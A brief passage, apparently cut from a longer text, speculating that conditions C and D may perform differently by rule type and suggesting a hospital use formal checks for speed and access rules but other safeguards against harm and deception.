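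The results may well differ by type of rule. If C beat D on speed limits and access permissions but not on harm or deception, a hospital should use formal checks for speed and access and look for other safeguards against harm and deception.
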